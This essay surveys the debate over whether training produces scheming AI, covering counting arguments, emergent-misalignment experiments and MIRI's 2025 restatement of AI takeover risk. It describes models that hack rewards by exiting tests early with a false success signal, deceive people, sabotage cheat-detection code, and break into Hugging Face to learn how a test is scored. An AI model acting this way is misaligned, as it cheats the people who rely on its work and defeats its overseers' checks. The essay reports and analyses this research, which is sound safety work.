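Many different goals could produce good behaviour in training. *Scheming AIs* (Joe Carlsmith, 2023) discussed whether this makes training likely to produce a *schemer*, an AI that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal would give an AI a reason to scheme, whereas only a few goals would make it behave well for the right reasons, so if training picks one of the goals that score well, it seems likely to pick a schemer's. Carlsmith gave this argument some weight, but put the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent if developers used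 ordinary methods to train goal-directed AI capable of it.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn. In Yudkowsky's example of three-pixel images, eight ways of sorting the images fit the teacher's labels, but only one is right about all three unlabelled images. With 1,000 unlabelled images, only one way in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would be right about them all. If training picked among these at random, networks would almost never classify new images well, but they often do. Belrose and Pope also doubted the argument's assumption that a network must have a single inner goal.

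Hubinger answered that they had counted the wrong things. A simple pattern of behaviour can arise from many more settings of the weights than a complicated one, so a count of settings correctly predicts that networks will often generalise. He thought such a count could still favour deception.

Suppose that each extra bit in a goal's description halves its chance of arising. A good goal that is ten bits shorter than each of 1,000 harmful ones would then be slightly more likely than all of them together, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If it were only five bits shorter, the harmful goals would together be about 31 times as likely as the good one. Nobody knows how to measure these lengths inside a network, and real training may not follow this rule. Belrose and Pope are therefore right that we can infer very little from the number of bad goals alone. But their argument doesn't show that training will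 produce good goals, and researchers have to find out by experiment which goals it tends to produce.

### From bad code to bad conduct

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming. About 20 per cent of its answers were harmful or hostile, and some recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers, and few people expected the training to have this effect. Betley and colleagues had chosen the eight questions partly because they produced striking answers, and on a set they had fixed in advance the rate was about 6 per cent.

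They also trained a model on the same flawed code but had the user ask for insecure code to use in a security class. That model did not become hostile, apparently because writing the code for a class implied something different about the writer. When *Nature* published the research in January 2026, Betley and colleagues reported rates of up to 50 per cent in some models.

In June 2025, OpenAI researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they linked to morally questionable characters and that became stronger after such training. A few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore the model. Training on a narrow task seems to have selected a character that the model had already learned from human writing.

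Betley's team had given their model bad examples on purpose. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Anthropic's Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues tested whether learning to cheat could have the same effect. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat ended the program early with a signal that the grader counted as success. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to deceive people and help attackers. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

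Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in conversation, but not on tasks where it acted as an agent. Instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. The model still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent, because cheating no longer implied that it was the kind of system that breaks rules.

These experiments support Hubinger's warning that training on a score can teach a model something its designers did not intend. They fit less well with the idea of a fixed alien goal, because the models' bad conduct resembled that of human villains and a one-sentence instruction changed it. Researchers also found the problem in systems they could still study and retrain. In 2026, however, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how a test was scored, which suggests that these remedies have not solved the problem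 in practice.

### MIRI's new version

In 2025 MIRI restated its case about AI risk to apply to trained systems. It published *The Problem*, an essay written mainly by Rob Bensinger, and in September Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both works emphasise that developers grow AI rather than design it.

MIRI now considers inner alignment more fundamental than outer alignment. Its old stories were about wishes that go wrong because the wisher leaves something out. It now argues that developers are nowhere near being able to make a wish at all, because they cannot put a chosen goal into a network or check that it is there. Its example is a tiger that has learned not to eat its trainer. The tiger associates certain actions with the whip, but does not care whether the trainer survives.

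MIRI also changed its argument for expecting agents, from theorems about consistent preferences to what long, difficult tasks require. The essay argues that completing such a task means overcoming one obstacle after another without giving up, and that this is what pursuing a goal amounts to. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, changes its plans whenever its opponent interferes but keeps playing to win. The new argument applies better than the old one to AI that companies train to finish tasks. But an assistant can persist within a task and still stop when its user tells it to, so persistence alone does not imply a goal for the whole world.

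| Older premise | What MIRI did with it in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Programmers write in the AI's goal | Dropped it: training produces goals that nobody chose |
| Human values are complex and fragile | Kept it, but as a secondary problem |
| Consistency makes an AI maximise a utility function | Replaced it with the argument from long, difficult tasks |
| Intelligence does not bring good goals | Kept it |
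| Most goals make power and resources useful | Kept it |
| AI will improve itself rapidly | Kept it, with less of the argument resting on it |
| Research can make superintelligence safe in time | Replaced it with a call for a worldwide halt |

MIRI still thinks people could understand intelligence in principle. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, in the book's online supplement, notes that scientists have a very poor record when they declare something beyond understanding. But MIRI no longer expects this understanding to come in time. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that Yudkowsky announced a "death with dignity" strategy in April 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke. By 2025 MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervened aggressively.

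Part of the new case still relies on counting possible goals. MIRI argues that most of them would be very bad for people, so most of humanity's "lottery tickets" will lose. MIRI is right that not knowing the outcome does not make good and bad outcomes equally likely. But training does not select goals at random the way a lottery draws tickets, which was Belrose and Pope's objection.

### What reviewers answered

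Clara Collier, who is herself worried about superintelligence, sharply criticised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in her review, *More Was Possible*. She objected that the technology had changed completely since 2008 while MIRI's conclusions had not. Yudkowsky had once argued that AI would have strange values because its values would change during rapid self-improvement. He now argued that it would have strange values because people grow AI instead of designing it. Collier asked why the book spends so long on how today's systems are made if the first argument is sound.

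She also thought that growing an AI might make it less alien, because it learns from human writing. The book's example of strange behaviour is "Sydney", a Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier found Sydney's jealousy recognisably human, and noted that open hostility like this had become extremely rare in ChatGPT, which had 700 million weekly users.

Sabien replied that the book and its supplement had already answered the point about human writing, and accused Collier of getting basic facts about the book wrong. Another reader, in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, found her review disappointing compared with reviews that criticised details without losing sight of the main argument. The experiments on emergent misalignment give some support to Collier's view that trained models fail in recognisably human ways. They also give some support to her critics, since human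 writing contains plenty of villains, and models that were polite in conversation did not always behave well elsewhere.

Collier's other main objection was that the book barely defends a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity gets only one real test, because a superintelligence would not let people learn from a mistake. Collier thought this made sense only if superintelligence would be radically unlike the systems people can study first. Yudkowsky answered that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. MIRI's reason is that an AI with no chance of seizing power is in a fundamentally different position from one that has a chance, so the first AI's good behaviour is weak evidence of how the second would behave.

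That difference would exist even if progress were slow, but it would matter less if the first AI able to seize power closely resembled one that people had studied for years. They would then have much better evidence about it than MIRI allows. A reader of *The Problem* estimated that three years of work on nearly human-level AI would make a takeover about a third as likely. The figure is only a guess, but it illustrates how someone can accept most of MIRI's premises and still reject its near-certainty.

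They can also disagree about what to do. *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* strongly supports MIRI's proposal to build an "off switch" for advanced AI development, but calls a long halt expensive and risky. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has helped choose AI safety grants, recommended the book to general readers, though he was less certain of its main premise. In *Book Review*, he recalled that when he asked MIRI why he should fund it over newer groups with more prestigious staff and supporters, it answered "moral clarity".
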